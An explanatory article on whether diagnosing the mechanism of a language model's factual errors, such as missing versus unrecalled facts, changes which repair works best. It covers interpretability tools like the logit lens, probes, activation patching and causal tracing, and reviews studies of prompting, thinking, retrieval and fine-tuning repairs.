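# Does diagnosing the mechanism of a model error change which fix works?

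## When would knowing the cause of an error help to fix it?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write and program. When a model makes a mistake, engineers can reword the prompt, give the model documents, train it further, or directly change its weights or internal states. Diagnosing an error means working out why the model made it. The evidence comes from the model's outputs and from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network and how they relate to what the network does. People who do this work often hope that finding the cause will also show them how to fix the error. This has to be tested for language models, and it could easily turn out to be false.

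*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question of which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. Suppose that a model answers "The Stone Roses". Training may not have stored the fact in the model's weights. Or the fact may be stored, and the model would correctly name the Boardwalk if asked where Oasis first played, but it can't recall the band when given the club. If the prompt included a web page about Manchester clubs, the model may have taken the wrong band from the page. Or it may have had nothing to go on and guessed when it should have said "I don't know".

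The user sees the same three words whatever caused the error. A benchmark that marks answers only right or wrong doesn't distinguish the causes either. Calderon and colleagues object to such scoring because facts a model lacks and facts it can't access call for different remedies. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) observes that the usual remedy for factual errors, a larger model with more training data, treats them as missing knowledge. The field therefore assumes this cause by default, even where nobody has diagnosed the error.

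Telling the causes apart takes further evidence. Behavioural diagnosis uses only the model's outputs, so anyone with access to a chatbot can do it by rephrasing the question, asking the reverse question, or sampling the same question many times. Internal diagnosis infers the cause from the model's weights, its attention, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. This usually requires access to the weights, which the companies behind many of the most powerful models keep private. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of access among the barriers to practical use.

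### What happens between question and answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the running vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its own output back to it. If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, then

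h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The stream at the end is therefore the starting vectors plus everything the components added, so researchers can ask how much one component contributed to an answer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, also called feed-forward networks) work on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes the common picture of an MLP block as a memory of keys and values, in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the stream and the second writes the associated content back. In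 this picture, attention heads gather "Boardwalk club" and "first gig" into one place, and some MLP block adds whatever training has associated with the combination. This is a simplification, since heads mostly move information and MLP blocks often recall facts, but both also do other things.

The weights are the numbers in all these matrices. They stay fixed once training ends, so the model uses the same weights for every user's question. A prompt changes only the activations, and only for that run. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, with no documents in the prompt. A fact in an answer can come from the weights or from the prompt, and it can fail to reach the answer from either source.

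### Kinds of error

An encoding failure is an error that occurs because the fact is not stored in the model's weights. In a recall failure, the fact is stored, but the model does not retrieve it when asked the question. Telling the two apart requires a test of whether the fact is stored that does not rely on the question that failed. For example, a model that gives the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk passes such a test if it names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis.

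A reasoning failure can occur only when a question requires combining facts, or applying a rule to a fact. Answering "Who sang for the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" requires identifying the band and then its singer. A model that gets each step right separately but the whole question wrong has the needed facts and has not combined them correctly. Whether an error is a reasoning failure can be disputed, so counts of errors by type depend partly on judgment. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test for systems that store notes for a model to use later, includes a note that a man named Marek gives his carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. The model had this note and was asked about a person who met the threshold. It answered "Probably — but not guaranteed", which the benchmark counts as a reasoning failure. The hedge is defensible, because under a strict reading of the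 note, seven years of friendship is necessary but may not be enough.

In a routing failure, information present in the prompt, or in some layer, does not reach the computation that needs it. For example, the web page in the prompt names Oasis, but the attention heads that feed the answer give more weight to another band on the page. Some errors could count as either routing or reasoning failures. If a model arrives at "Oasis" only in a late layer, for instance, too few layers may remain to look up the singer.

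In a calibration failure, the model's confidence, or its choice to answer at all, does not match how likely it is to be right. Confident guessing is the familiar case, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also describes as a calibration issue models declining to answer when the relevant information is in the prompt. A calibration failure can accompany another error. For example, a model that never stored the Boardwalk fact and guesses anyway has two faults, and developers can supply the fact or teach the model to abstain.

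A knowledge-action gap occurs when the right answer can be read from a model's internal states but the model's output does not match it. Identifying this gap therefore requires examining the internal states as well as the output.

One of these errors can cause another, and the label then depends on how far back one looks. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a repair framework for models that search for documents in several steps, has a category for searches that missed the needed evidence because the model had invented a name and searched for it. The document is missing because of a reasoning mistake one step earlier, so improving the search engine would not help much.

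### The repairs and what they cost

Prompting changes only the input. It is easy to try and to undo, and it needs no access to the weights. However, it leaves the model itself unchanged, and models can follow their instructions less well in long conversations.

Repeated sampling runs the same question several times and selects an answer, for instance the most common one. Thinking lets the model generate intermediate text before it answers. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged but use more computing time on every question. Calderon and colleagues add that using thinking efficiently requires recognizing when a direct answer will fail, which is itself a small diagnosis problem.

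Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. It can supply a fact that the weights lack, without any training. But somebody has to build and maintain the search system, each prompt gets longer, and the answer depends on the quality of the documents. RAG also allows routing failures, since the model can fail to use information in the prompt.

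Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. The change lasts, so users need no special prompt. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power and access to the model's training, and it can unintentionally change other behaviour.

Knowledge editing is narrower, changing selected weights so that the model states a different fact. ROME, one of the classic methods, alters a single matrix in one MLP block. An edit is permanent unless someone reverses it, and success on the target is little evidence of how the edit affected the rest of the model. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) therefore scores a repair on whether it restores the intended outputs, how far it moves the weights from their original values, and whether unrelated outputs stay the same.

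Steering changes a model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights. In one common method, a researcher records activations on examples of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, averages the difference, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. This takes little compute and is reversible. Barez and colleagues warn that such vectors often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the examples used to produce them.

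Any of these repairs can make the model get questions wrong that it previously got right. An instruction to abstain when unsure, for example, will stop some bad guesses but also suppress some correct answers. Diagnosis matters here because a fix applied only to the errors that need it changes fewer correct answers.

### Kind and place

"Diagnosis" can mean finding where in a model an error arises or identifying what kind of error it is, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues use the first sense when they divide practical interpretability into "Localizing (Diagnosis)" and "Steering (Intervention)". They define localizing as identifying the components that cause a behaviour. Calling the Boardwalk error a recall failure identifies the kind of error but not the components that cause it.

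Someone can know whether a model has stored a fact without knowing which component produces the error, or vice versa. A user who has no access to the weights can ask the reverse question, get the right answer, and conclude that the fact is stored, without knowing in which layer. A researcher with full access may find the exact MLP block that adds "The Stone Roses" to the residual stream and still not know whether the model ever stored the fact about Oasis.

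Knowing the kind of error helps in choosing a repair, for example documents for a missing fact or thinking for one that the model cannot recall directly. Knowing the error's location helps in applying a repair that targets a specific part of the model. Editing requires choosing a matrix and steering requires choosing a layer, but prompting requires neither. Localization can therefore help directly with only some repairs, and even then it doesn't always help. Barez and colleagues caution that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not offer reliable control over the behaviour, partly because several mechanisms may produce the behaviour jointly, and partly because other components may compensate when someone disables one mechanism.

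### What a diagnosis is worth

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the actions it leads to, and they count only decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise". Applied to repair, this standard becomes a short calculation. Let p(d) be the share of errors that are of type d, and S(d,f) the share of type-d errors that fix f repairs. Then

value of diagnosis = Σ_d p(d) · max_f S(d,f) − max_f Σ_d p(d) · S(d,f)

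The first term is the share of errors repaired by an engineer who knows the type of every error and picks the best fix for each type. The second is the share repaired by an engineer who knows only each fix's average success rate, and so applies the fix with the highest average to every error. The difference cannot be negative, because the first engineer could also use that fix for every error.

Two invented examples illustrate the calculation. In both, half of the errors come from missing facts and half from recall failures, and two fixes are available.

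| Example and fix | Missing facts repaired | Recall failures repaired | All errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, retrieval | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| First example, prompting | 2% | 25% | 13.5% |
| Second example, retrieval | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Second example, prompting | 2% | 50% | 26% |

In the first example, retrieval is the better fix for both recall failures and missing facts, so diagnosing an error doesn't change the choice of fix. An engineer would use retrieval every time and repair 57.5% of errors, with or without a diagnosis. This is true even though prompting works more than twelve times as well on recall failures as on missing facts, a gap that would justify claiming that the two types are real and respond differently to treatment.

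In the second example, the best fix depends on the type of error. Retrieval repairs 60% of the errors caused by missing facts, and prompting repairs 50% of the recall failures. Each type makes up half of the errors, so matching the fix to the type repairs 55% overall. Using retrieval for every error repairs 40%, so diagnosis raises the repair rate by 15 percentage points.

Jóźwiak, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) write in *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* that a biomarker can guide the choice of treatment only if there is a qualitative interaction, meaning that the new treatment is better than the old one at one level of the marker but not at the other. If the new treatment is better at both levels but by different amounts, the interaction is quantitative, and on efficacy alone every patient should get the new treatment. All five breast-cancer datasets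 behind their simulations show this second pattern. In one of them, patients on high-dose chemotherapy had a rate of relapse or death about 13% lower than other patients at the low level of the marker and more than 90% lower at the high level, so by that measure high-dose chemotherapy was the better choice at both levels.

Many patients would nonetheless hesitate to accept high-dose chemotherapy for a 13% reduction, with good reason, because of its side effects. The cost of fixing a model's errors can likewise make a diagnosis valuable when success rates alone do not. Suppose that, in the first example, running retrieval on a hundred errors costs as much as forty repairs are worth, while prompting is free. Retrieval then nets 20 points on missing facts and 15 on recall failures, while prompting nets 2 and 25. The best fix again depends on the type of error, and sorting the errors yields 22.5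 points on average, 5 more than using retrieval everywhere. If retrieval cost less than thirty repairs, sorting would gain nothing. A diagnosis may therefore not help even when a fix works better on one type of error than on another. It helps only if the best fix changes with the type, either on success rates alone or once costs are included.

The formula also assumes a perfect diagnosis, which no one has in practice. If the diagnosis in the second example is correct 80% of the time for both types of error, an engineer who follows it repairs 46.2% of the errors, and the gain shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 6. The gain disappears when accuracy falls to roughly two thirds. Below that, the engineer would repair more errors by ignoring the diagnosis and using retrieval for all of them. The computing time or skilled labour needed for the diagnosis also reduces the net gain.

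Computer scientists faced a very similar problem when they had several algorithms for one task and wanted to pick the best for each instance. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) compares the single best solver with a "virtual best solver", an imaginary selector that always picks the best algorithm for each instance. The gap between the two is the most that selection can gain. It is large when different algorithms win on different instances and the winners on some instances do badly on others. Achieving that gain also requires instance features that are informative and quick to compute.

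Their selector chooses separately for each instance, whereas an error type groups many errors together, so any taxonomy can hide differences that matter for repair. If two fixes each repair a different half of the recall failures, knowing that an error is a recall failure gives no reason to prefer either fix, though a selector that used finer distinctions could repair them all. If diagnosis helps little, therefore, the causes may not matter for repair, or the error types may just be too coarse.

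Kerschke and colleagues also describe running the algorithms one after another until one solves the problem, instead of selecting one in advance. An engineer can do the same with fixes when answers are easy to check, as they are for a program that comes with tests. This works less well for the Boardwalk question, because a person who could check the answer would rarely need to ask.

Measuring the value of a diagnosis takes a fair amount of data. Jóźwiak and colleagues note that detecting interactions of moderate size requires many patients, and a table of fixes against error types has the same problem when each cell holds only a few dozen errors. Because the formula never gives a negative value, noise alone will push the estimate above zero when the true value is zero. Choosing the fix for each type on one set of errors and counting the repairs on another guards against this.

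## How can the cause of an error be read from inside a model?

A researcher with access to a model's weights can record every number the network computes before it answers "The Stone Roses". Even for a short question to a mid-sized model, that is more than a million activations, none of them labeled. The researcher can simply examine these numbers, or can change some of them and check whether the answer changes too. If it does, that is much better evidence than observation alone that those numbers helped to cause the error.

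### The logit lens

A model normally turns only its last vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does the same with a vector z from an earlier point in the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

p(z) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(z))

LayerNorm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In the Boardwalk case, the lens might rank "Oasis" first at layer 18 and the start of "The Stone Roses" first from layer 25 on. That would suggest the model had retrieved the right band by layer 18 and later layers replaced it. The method needs no training, and as Zhang and colleagues explain, it works on the output of a single attention head as well as on the whole residual stream.

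A high rank for "Oasis" shows that the vector points partly towards that word, but later layers may ignore this. A low rank is even weaker evidence, because an early layer may carry the fact in a form the output matrix can't decode. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) rely heavily on the lens in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, but warn that it only approximates what a component encodes, particularly in early layers.

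### Probes and their controls

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To build one that detects errors, they might collect the activations h at one layer for a thousand right and a thousand wrong answers, and fit weights w and b so that

P(answer is wrong) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the probe on new answers. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

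A high AUROC shows that a probe can decode the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream carries a lot of information that has no effect on the answer, and a probe can pick up any of it. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. If most wrong answers in the training set concern obscure bands, the probe may learn to detect obscurity.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They sorted the errors by how much each depended on the subject, which they measured by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and recording how much the output probabilities changed. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association with Obama, while one that places an unknown Brenda Johnston in Portland is not drawing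 on anything about her. A truth probe on LLaMA-3-8B separated correct answers from errors like the Johnston one with an AUROC of 0.93, but from errors like the Obama one with only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. The subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which are public, gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48 on the same two comparisons.

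Two controls help show what a probe has found. In the shuffled-label control, researchers randomly reassign the "right" and "wrong" labels and retrain the probe. Any score it still reaches comes from chance or a flaw in the test. The other control is a text-only baseline, which uses the words but none of the activations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, which contains freely written model answers labelled by experts, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none significantly beat shuffled labels. But two supervised probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, another dataset of freely written answers, so internal signals don't always disappear under better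 controls.

A diagnostic probe should also add information that the outputs don't already provide, and the probe's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and repeated samples, and then added hidden states. For detecting invented security identifiers in answers from Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states alone scored 0.944, but adding them to the baseline raised its score only from 0.989 to 0.991. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone scored lower, at 0.829, but adding them raised the baseline more, from 0.820 to 0.849.

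None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property. To test this, a researcher can change the activations along the probe's direction w and see whether the answer changes. The comparison is an equally large change in a random direction, since a large enough change in any direction can affect the answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests use by copying an internal state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with an example in three runs:

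1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Rome".
3. The researcher repeats the second run but replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the first.

If the third run gives "Paris", that component carried information that was enough to change the answer. Repeating this for every component produces a map of the network. The effect often lies somewhere between no change and a full switch, so researchers measure it with the logit difference LD, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

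patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference. To test whether the model needs a component, researchers remove its output from a normal run. Patching a component can restore the preference even if the model does not need that component, for example because another one carries the same information. Back-patching, a variant of patching, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same model and is useful for errors in combining facts.

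The map also depends on how the researcher disrupts the prompt. The second run above swaps the subject for a similar one, but many studies instead add random noise to the subject's vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL and found that noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they don't dismiss the results obtained with it. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

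### Causal tracing, with one fact traced

Causal tracing is the version of patching with noise that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find where a model recalls a fact. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean state v at one token t and one layer ℓ. If s is the subject, r the relation and o the right answer, then

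tracing effect = p(o | noisy s, r, clean v(t,ℓ)) − p(o | noisy s, r)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced the Space Needle sentence in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which examines whether the tracing effect shows where to edit. The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the states around one layer brought the probability back to 0.462 (an invented figure), the tracing effect would be 0.461, half of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP output has little effect.

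Meng and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The right answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, around layer 17, raised it to 15.0%, recovering about a third of the drop. When they instead chose the best place to restore for each fact, the mean rose to 23.6%, recovering about four fifths of the drop. Picking the best of many places inflates that figure somewhat, but individual facts clearly differ from the average. For example, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, but the state at "Electric" did not.

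Tracing shows which states carry the information that leads to a right answer, but not which weights store the fact. It also needs a clean run in which the model answers correctly, so it cannot be applied unchanged to a question the model gets wrong.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few more meaningful directions. Zhang and colleagues give the equations:

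a = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. The list a is much longer than x, but training keeps most of its entries at or near zero by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. Each row of W_dec is a direction, called a feature, and the matching entry in a gives its strength. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and might find that one responds to Manchester bands.

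Unlike a probe, an SAE can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. But researchers name each feature by guessing from examples what it represents, and the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct may contain what matters for the error. An active feature may also have no effect on the answer, so researchers still need to remove or strengthen it and compare the result with that of changing other features. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracing errors through SAE features takes a lot of computing and expertise, usually works only on short prompts, and requires training new feature sets for each model.

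### Sorting factual errors into two mechanisms

Yu and colleagues combined the logit lens with patching to sort factual errors by cause. They started from an existing account of recall in two steps, either of which could fail. In the first, enrichment, MLP blocks in the lower layers write the model's associations with the subject into the residual stream. In the second, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers select the requested attribute.

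They built about 80,000 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and gave them to three models with six to seven billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they applied the lens to every layer's MLP output at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted enrichment as successful and called the error an extraction error. Otherwise they called it an enrichment error.

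| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Enrichment, share of errors | Extraction, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. Yet Pythia answered slightly fewer prompts correctly and had less than half GPT-J's share of enrichment errors. Part of the difference may come from how well the lens works on each model. The threshold is also easy to pass by chance. Llama-2 has 32 layers, so if the right answer's rank were random and independent in each, it would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 27% of the time. A good control would count how often the right answer for some other subject passes the same test.

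The patching experiment gives stronger evidence for the two types. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject, kept the cases in which this shifted the model towards the right answer, and copied single states between the noisy and original runs. The states with the largest effect came mostly from lower MLP blocks at the subject for enrichment errors, and mostly from upper-layer attention just before the answer for extraction errors. The lens test had measured only MLP outputs, so the sorting did not guarantee the result for attention. However, the noise failed to produce a preference for the right answer 86% of the time for enrichment errors, compared with 45% for extraction errors, so the enrichment result rests on a small and perhaps unusual set of cases.

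They also looked for differences outside the mechanism. In extraction errors, the subject's input vectors were more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17), and both associations were weaker in enrichment errors. They write that models are less certain in enrichment errors, but their table shows the opposite, with higher entropy, and so less certainty, in extraction errors (4.76 against 4.54).

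An extraction error looks much like a recall failure, since the model contains the right answer but does not output it. An enrichment error could be either an encoding failure or a recall failure, and distinguishing the two requires another test, such as sampling many answers to the same question.

Later studies have found similar faults but not the same groups. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) measured the layer at which the right answer first appears when a model gets factual questions in different languages. Attention at layer 15 was especially important in English but extracted the answer too rarely in other languages, and an intervention reactivated it. Cheang and colleagues' errors with a strong link to the subject resemble extraction errors, because a popular association overrides the right answer. But they made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, while extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's.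 Differences in the models and questions explain some of this gap. The tests also differ, since one measures whether the right answer was available and the other measures whether the subject drove the wrong one.

All of these prompts are short sentences with one right ending. Tan and colleagues tried internal diagnosis on 926 failures from ordinary benchmarks, using a method that traces the score difference between a wrong token and a better one back through the network. The method requires a single token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that corrects the answer. They found a suitable pair for 41% of failures in mathematics and for only 17% to 21% in programming, instruction following and agent tasks. Many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained, but in most of the usable cases outside mathematics the trace gave a plausible reason, most often that the model had given too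 little weight to a relevant word. For example, one small model used commas after a user had forbidden them, and the trace showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the model less likely to use them.

### How stable the findings are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats findings about a model's internals as estimates that might change with a different sample. The paper studies circuits, small sub-networks that researchers think produce a behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection's importance by patching or a faster approximation, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the most important connections.

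In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the fast approximation that larger models require, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues then redrew the set of prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. When the prompts were rephrased instead, the index was 0.80. Changing the analysis settings could affect the circuit far more. In one task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a different approximation produced a circuit of nine connections that shared only one with the typical circuit of six.

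They tentatively propose an index of 0.8 under redrawn prompts as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their evidence covers simple language tasks, small models and one family of search methods. The index also gives trivial and crucial connections equal weight, so circuits that look quite different could still share a stable core.

This variation matters less to someone examining a single error, because exact patching gives one definite result once the prompt and the corruption are fixed. A map averaged over many prompts may not explain a new error, since some of the variation between prompts is probably real. A researcher who sorts errors into types could repeat the sorting with another corruption method or threshold and report how many errors change type. If a third did, the diagnosis might be too unreliable to improve the choice of repair.

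### Describing an error and predicting its repair

A diagnosis can correctly describe an error's mechanism without changing the choice of fix. In the invented example, retrieval worked best for both types of error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, states that types of hallucination often have different mechanisms and "consequently" require different remedies.

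To repair these errors, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model with a training objective that strengthens the right answer in MLP outputs and weakens the wrong one in attention outputs. Llama-2 then correctly answered 47.6% of rephrased questions that it had previously got wrong in a set of Google queries, against 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its earlier right answers, against 82.3%. Knowing the two mechanisms may well have helped them design a better repair, but they applied both parts to every error instead of choosing a fix by error type.

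Cheang and colleagues come closer to a prediction because they sorted errors before fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions of one type while still answering those it had got right. After training on errors with a weak link to the subject, the model declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. After training on errors with a strong link, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. The internal diagnosis therefore predicted how well this repair would work. It would change an engineer's choice only if another repair, perhaps retrieval, did better on the errors with a strong link, and Cheang and colleagues tested only refusal.

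## Does it matter whether a fact is missing or only not recalled?

The refusal experiment tried only one repair. An experiment must try at least two repairs on both missing and unrecalled facts to show whether engineers should treat them differently. Three studies sort errors in roughly this way and then try to fix them, but only one compares supplying the missing knowledge with letting the model try again.

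### Errors made despite the knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite having it. They used trivia questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding) and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as missing if none of the six answers was right and as known if all six were. They dropped the remaining questions, about 5% of the total.

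A fact that passes this test has produced no error yet, so Simhi and colleagues had to provoke one. They wrote four kinds of prompt:

- a request for accurate answers
- a request in the voice of some character, such as a nervous student
- a story, with typos, about a student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass
- three other questions with wrong answers already filled in, which they call snowballing

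The models then got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. Even the request for accuracy caused some errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the request came before the question.

To repair the errors, they added an instruction before the prompt to give answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors made without that knowledge. The share corrected was higher for errors made despite the knowledge in all 24 comparisons.

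This result is less impressive than it looks. The model had answered all of the despite-knowledge questions correctly under the plain prompt, so deleting the text that provoked the errors would have repaired essentially all of them. The experiment measured how far one prompt undoes the effect of another. It also had no control with an irrelevant instruction. In the mildest setting, the prompt already asked for accuracy, and a second request with the same meaning still repaired 17% to 34% of the errors, so perhaps almost any change of wording would repair some of them. Errors that had persisted through six attempts were bound to be harder to repair. Simhi and colleagues write that the phrasing of the instruction is not crucial, but in their second test a close paraphrase cut the repair rate for Mistral's snowballing errors from about 50% to between 16% and 18%, though the gap between the two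 kinds of error remained.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), addresses some of this. It added ordinary prompts that human annotators rated as neutral, and the same three models still got 4% to 11% of known facts wrong. It also replaced the corrective instruction with steering, applied to 48 attention heads with a separate vector for each kind of error. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the models knew and 5% to 7% of the other errors. Since steering adds no words to the prompt, this gap is not just the result of one prompt cancelling another. But the known facts that a model got wrong varied with the type of prompt, and the overlap between two types was only 0.29 to 0.47 on the Jaccard index. Whether a model makes this kind of error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the question, so a list of facts it "fails to recall" would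 be out of date once the prompt was rewritten.

In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues also tried to diagnose errors from the model's internal state. They trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at the last token of the answer, using 1,000 examples each of correct answers, errors where the model knew the answer, and errors where it didn't. The classifier was about 50% accurate in most settings and 60% to 70% accurate under snowballing, compared with 33% for guessing. Its training labels came from the six sampled answers, so at best it could learn to reproduce a behavioural diagnosis. An accurate classifier would still be useful, because once trained it needs neither repeated samples nor the correct answer.

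Simhi and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge should consult an outside source or abstain, which is plausible, but they tested only prompting. Their data resemble the first invented example with the retrieval row left blank. The large gap in the prompting results therefore cannot show whether the two kinds of error need different fixes, so we can't tell whether sorting them has value in the sense of the earlier formula.

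The number of errors of each type also limits how much sorting can help. With two types, sorting can raise the share of repaired errors by at most the rarer type's share of all errors, because an engineer could instead apply the best fix for the more common type to every error. When asked to be accurate, Llama-3.1-8B made 842 errors on TriviaQA despite having the knowledge and 7,356 without it, so a perfect diagnosis could have raised the share of repaired errors by at most about 10 percentage points.

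### Facts that large models store but cannot recall

The proportions are reversed in larger models. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it. To check whether a model has stored a fact, they show the model the article's text up to where the answer would appear. The model completes the sentence eight times and answers a question about it eight times. If more than half of its answers are right on either task, the fact counts as encoded. They switch thinking off for this test because a model could otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

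In the recall test, the model answers four questions without the article, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse. The fact counts as known only if most of the model's answers to each question are correct. The Boardwalk error is a recall failure if the model completes the passage about Oasis but fails at least one of the four questions.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% or 12% with thinking. Larger size mainly helped models encode more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures grew to a third of all facts even with thinking.

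Models fail to recall encoded facts more often when the facts are obscure or the question reverses the direction in which the article states them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the reverse questions came with four options, most models did at least as well on them as on the direct ones, so they do seem to have encoded the association.

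The recall problem looks somewhat larger than it is because the storage test is easier to pass than the recall test. Storage requires one success in two tries, while recall requires four out of four, and a model that fails only a reverse question is counted as having a recall failure. The passage may also help a model guess an answer it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that nobody could guess from the context. Neither effect seems big enough to explain a gap this large.

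The repair they tested was thinking. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, and 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. The second range rests on few cases, since a model that has stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts is missing only about 40 to 110. The gains were also largest where recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on facts from obscure pages and 11 on facts from popular ones, so an engineer could use page views to guess where thinking will help, without diagnosing the model.

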